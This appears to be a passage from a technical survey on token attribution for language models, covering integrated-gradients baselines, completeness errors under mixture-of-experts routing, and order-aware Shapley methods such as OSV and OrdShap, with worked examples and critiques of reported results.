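*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* presents the trained mask of diffusion models as an advantage because the integration path then consists of states from training. Only the two ends of the path, the mask and the word, are such states. The points between them are mixtures that don't occur in masked training text.

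For decoders, most of which lack a mask token, *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses the end-of-sequence token as the baseline and describes it as neutral. But a model learns that this token marks the end of a text, so the baseline still carries information.

The path can also start from a second, meaningful text. If it runs from "very good" to "not good", the output falls from +1 to −1, and "not" receives the whole −2 because "good" never changes. This answers the narrower question of why the review is negative when "very good" would have been positive. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) applies integrated gradients to connections inside the network and gets good results with five steps, fewer than the 20 to 300 that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend. The paper suggests that avoiding the usual zero baseline may be one reason.

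### Tests on decoders

The discretized, uniform and sequential versions have been tried by their inventors only on BERT-type encoders. For models such as GPT-2, Enguehard suggests keeping earlier tokens fixed and masking later ones. Tokens would then join from left to right, giving "not" a score of 0 and "good" a score of −1. The overview in *FRInGe* (2026) describes other path methods that blur the input or follow curved routes through the data, but it isn't obvious what blurring a sequence of tokens would mean.

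The ordinary straight line has had a larger test on decoders. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, applied it with a zero baseline and 20 steps to six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. They compared it with input × gradient, which multiplies the embeddings by the gradient at the real text and so needs no path. The test replaced up to 20% of the tokens with padding, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next word fell. These are the results on story passages, where a lower number means a larger fall and a better ranking:

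| Method | LLaMA 1B | LLaMA 3B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 3B | Gemma 1B | Gemma 4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random scores | −0.41 | −0.34 | −0.51 | −0.54 | −0.63 | −0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | −1.36 | −0.77 | −2.06 | −1.80 | −0.81 | −0.51 |
| Input × gradient | −1.61 | −1.32 | −2.06 | −1.81 | −0.80 | −0.51 |

Twenty gradients along the path gave no better ranking than one gradient at its end, and a worse one on the LLaMA models. Liu and colleagues attribute the weakness partly to attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of the attention regardless of their meaning. The sinks distort the gradients most when α is small. Twenty steps may also be too few for these models.

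The replacement token affected the comparison. When Liu and colleagues removed tokens by setting their embeddings to zero, integrated gradients beat input × gradient in four of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, all on translation. The path's baseline was also zero, so this version of the test may favour integrated gradients.

Other work on decoders is divided. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses attribution to steer models while they generate text, found integrated gradients more reliable than plain gradients or gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input. Pramanik and Bastian argue that linear approximations miss too much of what happens in a decoder, so they add second-order scores.

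*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) used ten steps and held the attention weights fixed because the results looked more plausible. The scores were usually too concentrated on the most recent token. Fixing the attention also hides part of the mechanism. For example, some attention heads continue a repeated pattern by copying "B" after "A B … A". The scores for such a head highlight only "B", although the model needs both occurrences of "A" to find it.

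### When the path crosses a switch

Completeness assumes that the output changes smoothly along the path, but in a mixture-of-experts model the output may jump. The model's router sends each token only to the few subnetworks, called experts, with the highest scores. These scores change as the embeddings move along the path, so the router can suddenly select different experts.

Suppose one expert always returns 0, another always returns 1, and the router switches from the first to the second at α = 0.3. The output rises by 1, but the gradient is zero on both sides of the switch. The attribution scores therefore add up to 0 instead of 1, no matter how many steps are used.

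Nguyen measured this effect on OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts model, with 60 questions and a zero baseline. The residual is the part of the output change that the scores fail to account for:

residual = Σₜ |Σᵢ φᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾ − (fₜ(x) − fₜ(x′))| / Σₜ |fₜ(x) − fₜ(x′)|,

where t runs over the generated tokens. Nguyen either let the router choose again at each point or froze the choice of experts it had made for the real text. In the frozen version, the weights given to the chosen experts could still change. The median residuals were:

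| Routing | 20 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recomputed at every point | 56% | 121% | 47% |
| Frozen | | 37% | 17% |

Freezing lowered the residual for all 60 questions at 50 steps and for 57 of them at 200. Nguyen saw a similar pattern in pilot tests on Qwen and Mixtral models. On a simple linear model, the code's scores almost perfectly matched the exact ones, so a programming error is an unlikely explanation.

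The difference between the rows fits a result in *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026). For a continuously differentiable function, the completeness error equals the numerical integration error, so it approaches zero as the steps get finer. Switches between experts violate the differentiability condition. With frozen routing the error shrinks, but at 17% it is still well above the 5% that Sundararajan and colleagues aim for.

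Frozen routing also changes what the scores explain. Near the baseline, the model processes almost blank tokens with experts selected for real words, which wouldn't happen if the routing weren't frozen. Nguyen's Attribution Contract, a framework for stating what an attribution explains, therefore includes in the question whatever the analyst holds fixed.

Smoothness doesn't guarantee quick convergence either. Nguyen also tested a diffusion language model that makes its discrete choices during generation and reuses them along the path. For one version of the model, the residual fell from 27% at 128 steps to 13% at 2,048, with a small rise in between.

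## How can word order receive its own share of the score?

Shapley values, occlusion and integrated gradients can't distinguish between the two example models, because these methods never move "not" from in front of "good". To score word order, an analyst has to rearrange the words and record how the output changes. Lu and Datta's Order-sensitive Shapley Values (OSV) method adds this step to the Shapley formula. It splits each token into an occurrence feature (whether the token is present) and an order feature (whether it is in its original position).

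### A game with twice as many players

A text of n tokens becomes a game with 2n players, an occurrence feature and an order feature for each token. "Not good" has four: "not" occurs, "good" occurs, "not" is in its place, and "good" is in its place. A coalition is any selection of these features. For example, the coalition with both occurrence features and neither order feature includes both words but leaves their order open.

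The score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (2n − |S| − 1)! / (2n)! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where S runs over the coalitions of the other 2n − 1 features. This is the ordinary Shapley formula with 2n in place of n. The value function does the new work:

v(S) = E_order E_words [ f(text) ].

The analyst draws a random order for the tokens whose order features are missing, replaces the tokens whose occurrence features are missing, and averages the model's output over many draws. Lu and Datta assume that the possible orders don't depend on which words the text contains, so "good not" is as likely to be drawn as "not good", although people write "not good" far more often.

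The Shapley axioms still hold, so the 2n scores are complete, and an order feature scores zero if it never affects the model's output. If the analyst always keeps every order feature present, the order features score zero and the occurrence features receive their ordinary Shapley values. The rearranging step doesn't depend on the Shapley formula, and Lu and Datta suggest that other methods, such as LIME, could also use order features.

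### Absolute position and relative order

There are two ways to remove an order feature. In the absolute-position intervention, tokens whose order features are present stay exactly where they are, and the others trade places at random. In the relative-order intervention, the tokens whose order features are present can also slide left or right together, as far as the ends of the text allow. For the four-token sequence a b c d, the possible arrangements are:

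| Order features present | Absolute position | Relative order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| those of a and b | abcd, abdc | abcd, abdc, cabd, dabc, cdab, dcab |
| those of a and c | abcd, adcb | abcd, adcb, badc, dabc |

The second row shows that the relative version preserves distances as well as sequence, since "a" and "c" always stay two places apart.

Under the absolute intervention, removing a single order feature has no effect, because the only free position is the token's original one. Under the relative intervention, adding a single order feature has no effect when all the others are missing, because its token can still move to any position.

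Analysts can use absolute scores to learn whether a token matters because of its exact position, such as third in the text, and relative scores to learn whether it matters because of its position relative to other tokens. The second question is usually more sensible for language. Lu and Datta also use the difference between the two scores to test whether a model relies on absolute position when it shouldn't.

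### Scores for "not good"

In the running example, order matters only when both words are present. The order-sensitive model returns −1 for "not good" and +1 for "good not", so its average output is 0 when the order is not fixed. Under the absolute intervention, either order feature alone fixes the order, because putting one word in its position leaves only one position for the other.

The four features can join in 24 orders. The order feature of "not" changes the score only if it joins third, after both words and before the other order feature. This happens in 2 of the 24 orders, and each time the score falls from 0 to −1. Its share of the score is therefore −2/24 = −1/12, and the order feature of "good" receives the same share.

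The occurrence of "not" contributes nothing in the 12 joining orders where it comes before "good". In the other 12, it lowers the score by 1 in the two where neither order feature has joined yet and by 2 in the remaining ten. Averaged over all 24 orders, its share is −22/24 = −11/12. The same calculation gives "good" a share of 2/24 = 1/12.

Under the relative intervention, both order features have to be present to fix the order. Each then contributes −1 whenever it joins last, in 6 of the 24 joining orders. The complete results are:

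| Feature | Order-sensitive model, absolute | Order-sensitive model, relative | Order-blind model, either |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "not" occurs | −11/12 | −3/4 | −1 |
| "good" occurs | 1/12 | 1/4 | 0 |
| "not" is in its place | −1/12 | −1/4 | 0 |
| "good" is in its place | −1/12 | −1/4 | 0 |
| Sum | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The scores now differ between the two models. The order-blind model has order scores of zero and keeps its ordinary Shapley values, while the order-sensitive model has negative order scores.

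Swapping the words changes the output by 2, but the two order features together receive only −1/6 under the absolute intervention. This is partly because OSV compares the real order with an average over orders, here 0, rather than with the reversed text. The occurrence features also share the credit, because most of the effect of order depends on both words being present. Under the relative intervention, the order features receive a total of −1/2 for the same model and text, so order scores aren't comparable across interventions.

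### How large could the order scores get?

Lu and Datta consider an extreme case in which a model returns the same neutral score whenever any order feature is missing. They conclude that order features should dominate such a model's scores, especially in long texts.

Suppose the words in a text of n words contribute independently, so that the model adds up one weight per word when the order is intact and returns 0 otherwise. Each word's weight then depends on n + 1 features, the word itself and all n order features, and the Shapley formula splits that weight equally among them. The order features together receive n/(n + 1) of the total, or 10/11 for a text of ten words.

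But suppose the model returns 1 for the complete text in its original order and 0 for everything else. All 2n features are then equally necessary, so each scores 1/(2n). The order features together receive only half of the total, although this model also depends completely on order. The order share is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the model responds to missing words.

Real models are less extreme. Lu and Datta point out that most sentiment models and most people would still call "film the good very is" positive. They expected, and found, larger order scores on tasks that depend more on grammar.

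### A test with known answers

The first experiment used the three symbol tasks for which ordinary Shapley values had been identical: detecting a repeated symbol at the start, two equal neighbours anywhere, or any repetition at all. For each task, Lu and Datta trained an LSTM, which is a recurrent network that reads one symbol at a time, and a two-layer transformer encoder, using five random seeds for each network. All the models reached at least 98% accuracy.

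For sequences such as 1 1 2 3 4 5 6 7, OSV with the absolute intervention credited the occurrence of the first two symbols in all three models. It also credited their order features in the first two models, but not in the third, which only requires a repetition somewhere. The relative intervention spread the first model's order credit over all eight positions, because disturbing any of them almost always moves the repeated symbols away from the start. The second model's scores hardly changed, because the repeated symbols only have to stay next to each other.

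Lu and Datta then measured how well each method's scores correlated with the known answers. For the transformers, the averages were:

| Method | Occurrence and order features | Occurrence features only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OSV, absolute | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| OSV, relative | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Ordinary Shapley values | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| Saliency (the gradient at the input) | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Integrated gradients, zero position baseline | 0.05 | 0.55 |
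| Integrated gradients, shuffled position baseline | 0.12 | 0.52 |

The 0.76 for ordinary Shapley values overstates how well they handle word order, because it includes a task where order is irrelevant. A method that scores the occurrences perfectly and gives every order feature zero has a correlation of 1 on that task, the third, and about 0.65 on the two where order matters, which averages 0.77. The 0.89 for the relative version may understate its performance, because the known answer on the first task credits only the first two positions, which is correct for the absolute question but not for the relative one.

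The gradient methods had to score word embeddings and position embeddings separately. Their results were poor even for occurrence features and varied widely between models, with standard deviations of up to 0.61. These methods also require position embeddings, which a decoder without positional encodings, like those that Haviv and colleagues trained, does not have. OSV needs only the model's inputs and outputs.

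### Sentences with the same words

HANS is a test set for models that judge whether one sentence entails another. It contains pairs such as "The doctors visited the lawyers" and "The lawyers visited the doctors", which use the same words even though the first sentence doesn't entail the second. A BERT model trained on MNLI, a large set of ordinary sentence pairs, correctly classifies less than 20% of the pairs without entailment.

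Lu and Datta compared this model with two attempts to repair it. One added inverted sentences to the training data, for example pairing "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" with "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". The other gave BERT further training on examples that a simple bag-of-words model had failed to learn. The score was the probability of entailment minus the probability of non-entailment, so positive attributions push towards entailment. The table gives the totals for pairs without entailment, followed by accuracy on HANS and on a follow-up set in which the second sentence simply repeats the first:

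| Model | Occurrence total | Order total | Accuracy on HANS | Accuracy on repeated sentences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original BERT | 1.01 | −0.60 | 58% | 100% |
| Trained with inverted sentences | 0.36 | −0.58 | 67% | 64% |
| Trained on hard examples | 0.37 | −0.69 | 72% | 94% |

Adding inverted sentences improved accuracy on HANS, but nearly all of the change was in the occurrence features. The model became less likely to predict entailment when two sentences shared words, but it did not rely more on their order. Lu and Datta suspected that this would cause mistakes elsewhere and built the follow-up set to check. Every sentence entails itself, yet the model failed to predict entailment for 36% of the repeated sentences. Ordinary Shapley values did not reveal this problem. On pairs that swap two nouns, they gave identical explanations for the two repaired models.

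The paper's abstract says that the original BERT uses only the occurrence of words, which goes further than these numbers support. Order pushed this model towards the right answer, with a total of −0.60, but too weakly to outweigh the shared words.

The case for the model trained on hard examples is also less clear than the table suggests. Its order total differs from the original's by only 0.09. On pairs where entailment holds, the order totals were −0.37 for the original model, −0.09 with inverted sentences and −0.22 with hard examples. Here a negative total pushes towards the wrong answer, so the model trained with inverted sentences did best. Lu and Datta explain this as overfitting, but how the two models compare at learning order still depends on which half of HANS is used.

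A large order score wouldn't prove that a model understands who visited whom either. *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation* (2023) trained a BERT model to give shuffled text an extra label for invalid input. The model became highly sensitive to word order, and OSV would probably give it large order scores simply because it rejects rearranged sentences. The model also became more robust on HANS, so learning to reject shuffled text may have taught it something useful about grammar, but the order scores alone wouldn't show how much.

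### Negation on the wrong side

In the second study, Lu and Datta generated 3,072 sentences similar to the running example, such as "The movie is not good" and "The movie is very bad". They computed absolute OSV scores for four sentiment models, using a mask token in place of missing words. All four models classified at least 99% of the sentences correctly.

The order features of both words in "not bad" were large in every model. They were smaller in "not good", and negligible for BERT and DistilBERT. This is probably because "not" has a negative tone of its own, which pushes a review containing "good" towards the right answer regardless of the word's position, whereas a model must recognise the construction to read "not bad" as praise.

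If BERT's predictions don't depend on whether "not" comes before or after "good", then putting "not" after "good" should cause errors. Lu and Datta tested this by adding neutral phrases such as "not gonna lie" to the end of sentences without negation, as in "The movie is good not gonna lie". Accuracy on positive sentences fell to 85% for both BERT and DistilBERT but stayed at 100% for RoBERTa and StructBERT, which had larger order scores.

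Two controls narrow down the cause of the errors. With a comma before the added phrase, BERT scored 99% and DistilBERT 96%. With the phrase at the beginning of the sentence, they scored 100% and 99%. A negative word somewhere in the text was therefore not enough to cause the errors. The models' predictions depend on whether "not" is right next to the adjective, so the models are not fully order-blind, but the predictions depend less on which side it is on. Even without the comma, the models got most of the sentences right.

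### Verbs and distant subjects

The third study asked whether a model chooses "is" or "are" to match a distant subject. It used masked language models with no further training, on two kinds of sentence:

- With an object relative clause: "The surgeons that the chef admires are short."
- With a subject relative clause: "The surgeons that admire the chef are short."

In both, "chef" is a distraction because it is singular and closer to the verb than the real subject is. Order scores were much larger here than in the sentiment and entailment studies. The word "that" mattered as an order feature but not as an occurrence feature, which makes sense because it marks where the clause begins but isn't singular or plural.

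Lu and Datta then compared the absolute and relative order scores of the subject. A positive gap suggests that the model relies on the subject's absolute position near the start of the text. As a check, they put one of 23 punctuation marks or symbols in front of each sentence, which moves every word one place to the right. The arrows show accuracy before and after this change:

| Model | Gap, object clause | Accuracy, object clause | Gap, subject clause | Accuracy, subject clause |
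| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DistilBERT | 0.04 | 91% → 86% | 0.12 | 92% → 79% |
| BERT-base | −0.03 | 93% → 93% | 0.11 | 99% → 94% |
| BERT-large | −0.05 | 81% → 81% | 0.09 | 96% → 92% |
| RoBERTa | −0.04 | 71% → 71% | 0.09 | 72% → 64% |

In all four models, accuracy fell more where the gap was larger. In three of them, a stray symbol did not reduce accuracy at all on sentences with object clauses. If the symbol's content were disturbing the models, it should have reduced accuracy by a similar amount on both kinds of sentence.

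*The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings* (2022) also suggests that models can depend too much on absolute position. It finds that models with learned absolute encodings break down when a sentence's position numbers don't start from zero.

### Shuffled text as evidence

OSV feeds the model texts that are both shuffled and incomplete. Nearly all of these inputs are out of distribution, but Lu and Datta accept this because they want to explain the model rather than the data.

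They take this distinction from *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), which argues that the choice should depend on the application. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) add that the interventional and conditional value functions agree only when the features are independent.

Staying true to the data would defeat the purpose of order features. If the analyst allowed only orders that people would plausibly write, the words alone would nearly determine the original text of a sentence like "The movie is very good", which has few such orders. The order features would then score close to zero even in a model that depends heavily on order. They would keep a substantial score only in sentences such as "Anna owes Ben money", where a different order also makes sense.

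The follow-up tests are therefore important evidence, because they use whole sentences instead of random arrangements. In all three studies, the follow-up test confirmed a weakness that OSV had suggested. But Lu and Datta designed each test around what the scores had suggested, and three successes don't show how often the scores would suggest a weakness that isn't there.

### The cost of more players

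OSV doubles the number of players, which squares the number of coalitions. Eight tokens have 256 coalitions in the ordinary game and 65,536 in OSV, and the analyst also has to average over random orders within each coalition. Sampling makes this manageable. On the symbol tasks, OSV needed 2,299 to 2,485 model evaluations per sequence, roughly seven times as many as ordinary Shapley values, which needed about 330.

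These figures are for global explanations, which average the scores over many texts of the same form. Lu and Datta used them in most of their experiments because they are faster to approximate. One HANS template took about five minutes. The longest texts in these studies were short sentence pairs. A prompt of several thousand tokens would require far more computation unless the analyst scored whole sentences or paragraphs instead of tokens.

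### From encoders to decoders

The 2022 paper used LSTM classifiers, transformer encoders and masked language models, but no autoregressive transformers. No one appears to have published an application of OSV to a decoder since. Hill and colleagues tested only BERT-type encoders with OrdShap, which also separates a feature's value from its position.

Several studies of decoders address related questions. Singhvi and colleagues scored pairs of words in GPT-2, and Amara and colleagues adapted Shapley values to text generation, but neither study rearranged the words. *Bring Your Own Data! Self-Supervised Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023) swapped random pairs of words in Wikipedia sentences and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed in models from GPT-2 to LLaMA. This method gives one number for the whole text, so it doesn't show which word's position caused the change.

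*Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) studied Gemma 4 and Qwen3 models on prompts that contain many items, such as a long list of texts to classify by sentiment. It shuffled the items 50 times within each of six patterns and used input × gradient to measure the importance of each position in the list. Because each position holds different items across the shuffles, the average shows where the model's attribution is concentrated regardless of content. But each token still receives a single score, with no separate share for its position.

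OSV should be easy to apply to a decoder when the text being explained is inside a fixed prompt. In the running example, the analyst could rearrange the words of the review and leave the final "is:" in place. Explaining the next word of ordinary text is harder, because a decoder predicts it from the last position. If the analyst reorders the words of "So long and thanks for" freely, the text will often end in "long" or "and", so the model will be continuing a different phrase. The last word's order feature would then probably be large in almost any text. The analyst could prevent this by keeping the last word in place, but then couldn't score its position.

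Tokens are also poor units to rearrange because many words consist of several tokens. Shuffling them can break up words as well as change their order. Moving whole words avoids this, but swapping two words with different numbers of tokens also shifts every token between them, so the absolute intervention no longer keeps the other positions fixed.

Comparing absolute and relative scores could be especially useful for decoders. *What Do Position Embeddings Learn?* (2020) reports that encoders' position embeddings mainly capture local position, while those of autoregressive decoders capture absolute position. A GPT-2-type model might therefore show a larger gap between the two scores than BERT does. In a rotary model, any gap would have to come from less direct sources, such as the causal mask.

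## How can a score show what moving a token would do?

Lu and Datta's order features measure how much it matters that a token is in its original place, but not what the token would contribute elsewhere or whether moving it later in the text would raise or lower the output. OrdShap, which Hill and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2025, gives each token a separate score for every position. It draws on a branch of game theory in which the value of a coalition depends on the order of its members.

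### Coalitions with an order

An ordinary value function assigns one number to each set of players. *The Shapley Value for n-Person Games in Generalized Characteristic Function Form* (Nowak and Radzik, 1994) lets each ordering of a set have its own value, so "not good" and "good not" can count as two different coalitions. *Implementation of a Value for Generalized Characteristic Function Games* (Michalak and Rahwan, 2014) mentions a practical case in which several universities share the cost of a foreign expert's visit, and the cost depends on the route.

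To calculate what a newcomer adds to an ordered coalition, we have to decide where the newcomer stands. Nowak and Radzik always put it last, so the joining order and the word order coincide. Sanchez and Bergantiños (1997), in *On values for generalized characteristic functions*, instead average over every place it could take. In the running example, where the order-sensitive model returns −1 for "not good" and +1 for "good not", the two rules give:

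| Word | Contribution if it joins first | If it joins second, placed last | Nowak–Radzik value | If it joins second, average place | Sanchez–Bergantiños value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| not | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1/2 |
| good | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | +1/2 |

Under Nowak and Radzik's rule, "not" is a null player, because adding it to the end of a text never changes the score. But adding it before "good" reverses the score, so this rule misses too much for language. Feng, Driessen and Still also prefer the later rule in *Consistency to the Values for Games in Generalized Characteristic Function Form*. They find it fairer because it considers every position in which a player could join.

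Both sets of values add up to the full group's average score over all orderings, here (−1 + 1)/2 = 0. The Sanchez–Bergantiños value is the ordinary Shapley value of a game in which each set of words receives its average score over all orderings. This averaging hides the direction of the effect, so a model with the opposite rule, +1 for "not good" and −1 for "good not", would get the same values of −1/2 and +1/2.

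### A score for every token at every position

OrdShap keeps the positions apart. It first rearranges the whole text and then masks the absent tokens. If it rearranged only the tokens that are present, a token on its own would have nowhere to move. The score of token i at position ℓ is

γ(i, ℓ) = Σ [ (|S| − 1)! (n − |S|)! / ((n − 1)! n!) ] × [ v(S, σ) − v(S without i, σ) ],

where S runs over the coalitions that contain token i, and σ over the arrangements that put token i at position ℓ. There are (n − 1)! such arrangements, so γ(i, ℓ) is the token's ordinary Shapley value averaged over all of them. The scores form a matrix with one row per token and one column per position.

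Hill and colleagues summarise each row with two numbers. The value score is the row's average, which they prove to be a Sanchez–Bergantiños value. The position score is the slope of the straight line that best fits the row. It is positive if the token contributes more at later positions and negative if it contributes less.

For "not good", the matrix follows from the Shapley values of the two arrangements, assuming that a masked word affects the score no more than a deleted one. "Not" is at position 1 only in "not good", where its Shapley value is −1, and at position 2 only in "good not", where it is 0:

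| Model and word | Position 1 | Position 2 | Value score | Position score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Order-sensitive, "not" | −1 | 0 | −1/2 | +1 |
| Order-sensitive, "good" | +1 | 0 | +1/2 | −1 |
| Order-blind, "not" | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Order-blind, "good" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The position scores distinguish the two models and show the direction of the effect. The review becomes more positive if "not" moves later or "good" moves earlier.

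The size of a position score is harder to interpret. Hill and colleagues describe the score as the change in the model's output when the token moves, but the formula measures only the change in that token's own contribution. For example, moving "not" to the end raises the output by 2, from −1 to +1, but the position score of "not" is only +1 because the contribution of "good" also rises by 1.

A token can have a position score of 0 even when moving it changes the output. Suppose a model returns 1 if the first word is "good" and 0 otherwise, and the text is "um good". Masking "um" never changes the output, so its whole row is zero. But moving "um" to the end raises the output from 0 to 1, because "good" is then the first word. OrdShap attributes the whole increase to "good".

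### What the scores add up to

The value scores of the order-sensitive model add up to 0, but its output on "not good" is −1. In general, the value scores add up to the model's average output over all arrangements of the text, minus its output when every token is masked. They are therefore complete for this average but not for the text the analyst wants to explain. Lu and Datta's occurrence and order scores do add up to −1.

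The matrix is also the same for every arrangement of the same words. "Good not" has the scores in the table above, and "Anna owes Ben money" has the same scores as "Ben owes Anna money". Word order matters only when the analyst looks up each token's entry at its actual position. For "not good", these entries are −1 and 0, which add up to the correct output. With more than two words, the entries generally don't add up to the output, because each one keeps one token in place while the others are shuffled.

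In an example from the OrdShap paper, someone draws six items in the order hat, hat, hat, bag, right glove, right glove. A hat is worth 3 if it comes after the bag and nothing if it comes before. A pair of gloves is worth 2 after the bag, but two right gloves don't make a pair. The sequence is therefore worth 0, and every item's ordinary Shapley value is 0.

If a hat is at position ℓ, the bag comes before it in (ℓ − 1)/5 of the arrangements. The hat and the bag then share the 3 points equally. The rows are therefore:

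| Item | Position 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Value score | Position score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each hat | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.75 | +0.3 |
| Bag | 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 2.25 | −0.9 |
| Each glove | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The value scores add up to 4.5, the average worth of a shuffled sequence, and the entries at the real positions add up to 2.7. Both totals are wrong, because the actual sequence is worth nothing. But unlike the ordinary Shapley values, the scores show that the hats and the bag could be valuable in another order.

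The paper calls the position score of "Hat" strongly negative and says that hats lose value in later positions. This contradicts the paper's definition and an earlier sentence in the same passage, which says that hats gain value in later positions. The description fits the bag, so it is probably a mistake. The conference slides by Hill and colleagues also explain a positive position score as "more important when later".

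### Two ways to estimate the scores

An exact calculation goes through every coalition in every arrangement. Ten tokens have 1,024 coalitions and 3,628,800 arrangements, or about 3.7 billion combinations. Hill and colleagues therefore propose two approximations.

The sampling method estimates the full matrix. For each of the n tokens, it draws L random arrangements and K random coalitions per arrangement, and records the token's contribution at its resulting position. The number of model evaluations grows with n × K × L.

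The least-squares method skips the matrix and estimates only the two summary scores. It fits a formula that predicts the output for each sampled coalition and arrangement by adding up, over the tokens present,

value score + (position − average position) × position score.

Because every token is equally likely to land at any position, the position terms average out, so the method can calculate the value scores first. It does this with KernelSHAP, a standard method for estimating Shapley values by regression, and then fits the position scores to what remains. All the tokens share one set of evaluations, so the number of evaluations grows only with K × L. In the paper's main text, the formula for the sum of the value scores has a plus sign before the all-masked output that should be a minus sign, as it is in the proof.

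The paper proves that the fit recovers the value scores but doesn't prove this for the position scores, and the two definitions can give different position scores. The fit uses the full text only to set the sum of the value scores, so the position scores come entirely from incomplete texts. For "Not good", the only incomplete texts are single words, which can't be reordered. The fit therefore gives both words a position score of 0 instead of +1 and −1.

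Longer texts have many incomplete versions in which order matters, but the fit weights them differently from the Shapley formula. In the example with six items, the fit gives 0.303 for each hat and −0.909 for the bag, almost the same as the slopes. In a sequence of 150 items, it would give a similar pair scores about 1.6 times the slope. The sign would still be right, but scores from the two methods aren't interchangeable.

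The least-squares method is much faster than sampling but slower than ordinary KernelSHAP. For one set of hospital records, it took 27 seconds per patient on average, compared with 23 minutes for sampling and 0.7 seconds for KernelSHAP. For film reviews, it took 55 seconds, compared with 11 minutes for sampling and 2 seconds for KernelSHAP. Hill and colleagues used the least-squares method in their experiments unless they stated otherwise.

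### Seven kinds of token

One experiment had known answers. Hill and colleagues generated 200 sequences of ten tokens from seven types and used a model that adds up the tokens' worth, which for some types depends on the position i. For this model, the correct scores follow directly from the definitions:

| Token | Worth at position i | Value score | Position score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 + 0.1i² | 5.85 | 1.1 |
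| B | 0.1i² | 3.85 | 1.1 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The other three types are the negatives of A, B and C, with the signs of both scores reversed. A single score per token can't separate the types, because A is worth 2.1 at position 1, B is worth 1.6 at position 4 and 2.5 at position 5, and C is always worth 2. Plotting the value score against the position score separated all seven types. It still did so when the model was made non-linear with a sigmoid function, which squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. KernelSHAP, LIME and the other methods tested could not separate the types.

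This experiment suits OrdShap well because each token's value doesn't depend on the other tokens and either stays the same at every position or changes steadily in one direction along the sequence. A phrase like "not good" is a harder case because its effect depends on the two words' relative positions.

### Hospital records and film reviews

The main experiments used intensive care records from two databases, MIMIC-III and eICU. Each patient's record was a sequence of up to 150 codes for tests, infusions and medications. Hill and colleagues trained small BERT models to predict whether the patient would die and whether the stay would last at least three days. They also tested a DistilBERT model on classifying the sentiment of IMDB film reviews.

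The OrdShap paper tests its position scores by moving the tokens with the largest scores towards the end if the score is positive, or towards the beginning if it is negative. These moves should raise the probability of the class that the model originally predicted. The measure is an area under a curve, where higher is better. On eICU mortality, OrdShap reached 0.963 and the best other method 0.792. The lead was smaller on the two MIMIC-III tasks, with 0.809 against 0.764 for length of stay and 0.808 against 0.783 for mortality.

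The other methods' poor results are unsurprising, because their scores don't indicate which way to move a token. A positive Shapley value means that a token supports the prediction in its current position, not that moving the token to the end would increase that support. The test shows that ordinary scores can't replace position scores, but it doesn't compare OrdShap with another method designed to measure order.

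On film reviews, OrdShap scored 0.883 and integrated gradients 0.874, with standard errors of 0.008 and 0.009. Hill and colleagues conclude that the model can judge sentiment regardless of sentence order. They used whole sentences as units here, so a phrase such as "not good" always stayed intact. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether OrdShap can detect the effects of word order within a sentence.

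To test the value scores, they either kept only the highest-scoring tokens (inclusion) or masked them (exclusion), then shuffled the result and checked how often the prediction stayed the same. Inclusion should preserve the prediction, so higher is better. Exclusion should change it, so lower is better:

| Task | Inclusion, KernelSHAP | Inclusion, OrdShap | Exclusion, KernelSHAP | Exclusion, OrdShap |
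| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| eICU, length of stay | 0.904 | 0.913 | 0.626 | 0.573 |
| eICU, mortality | 0.801 | 0.809 | 0.730 | 0.724 |
| MIMIC-III, length of stay | 0.898 | 0.899 | 0.805 | 0.788 |
| MIMIC-III, mortality | 0.855 | 0.862 | 0.485 | 0.472 |
| IMDB, sentiment | 0.863 | 0.866 | 0.766 | 0.779 |

OrdShap had the best result of the seven methods in nine of the ten comparisons, but KernelSHAP did better on exclusion on IMDB. Most of the differences are smaller than the standard errors, which range from about 0.01 to 0.03. The test also favours OrdShap, because the test shuffles the tokens and OrdShap's value scores are averages over shuffled sequences. If order hardly affects the IMDB film-review model, ordinary Shapley values may do just as well there as averages over different arrangements.

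Hill and colleagues also examined one patient whose predicted stay was under three days. KernelSHAP gave a bedside glucose test a high score. According to OrdShap, the test mattered mainly because of its position, and placing it later in the record moved the prediction towards a longer stay. Potassium chloride, a treatment for a usually minor deficiency, had a high value score and a small position score. This explanation is medically plausible, but it describes how the model responds to rearranged records, some of which could never occur in a hospital.

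### Averaging over a dataset instead

An analyst can also study position without moving any tokens. Dickinson and Meyer (2022), in *Positional SHAP (PoSHAP) for Interpretation of machine learning models*, trained recurrent networks on peptides (short chains of amino acids). They calculated ordinary SHAP values for every peptide in a test set, then averaged them for each amino acid at each position. The resulting matrix is like OrdShap's, but describes a whole dataset instead of a single input.

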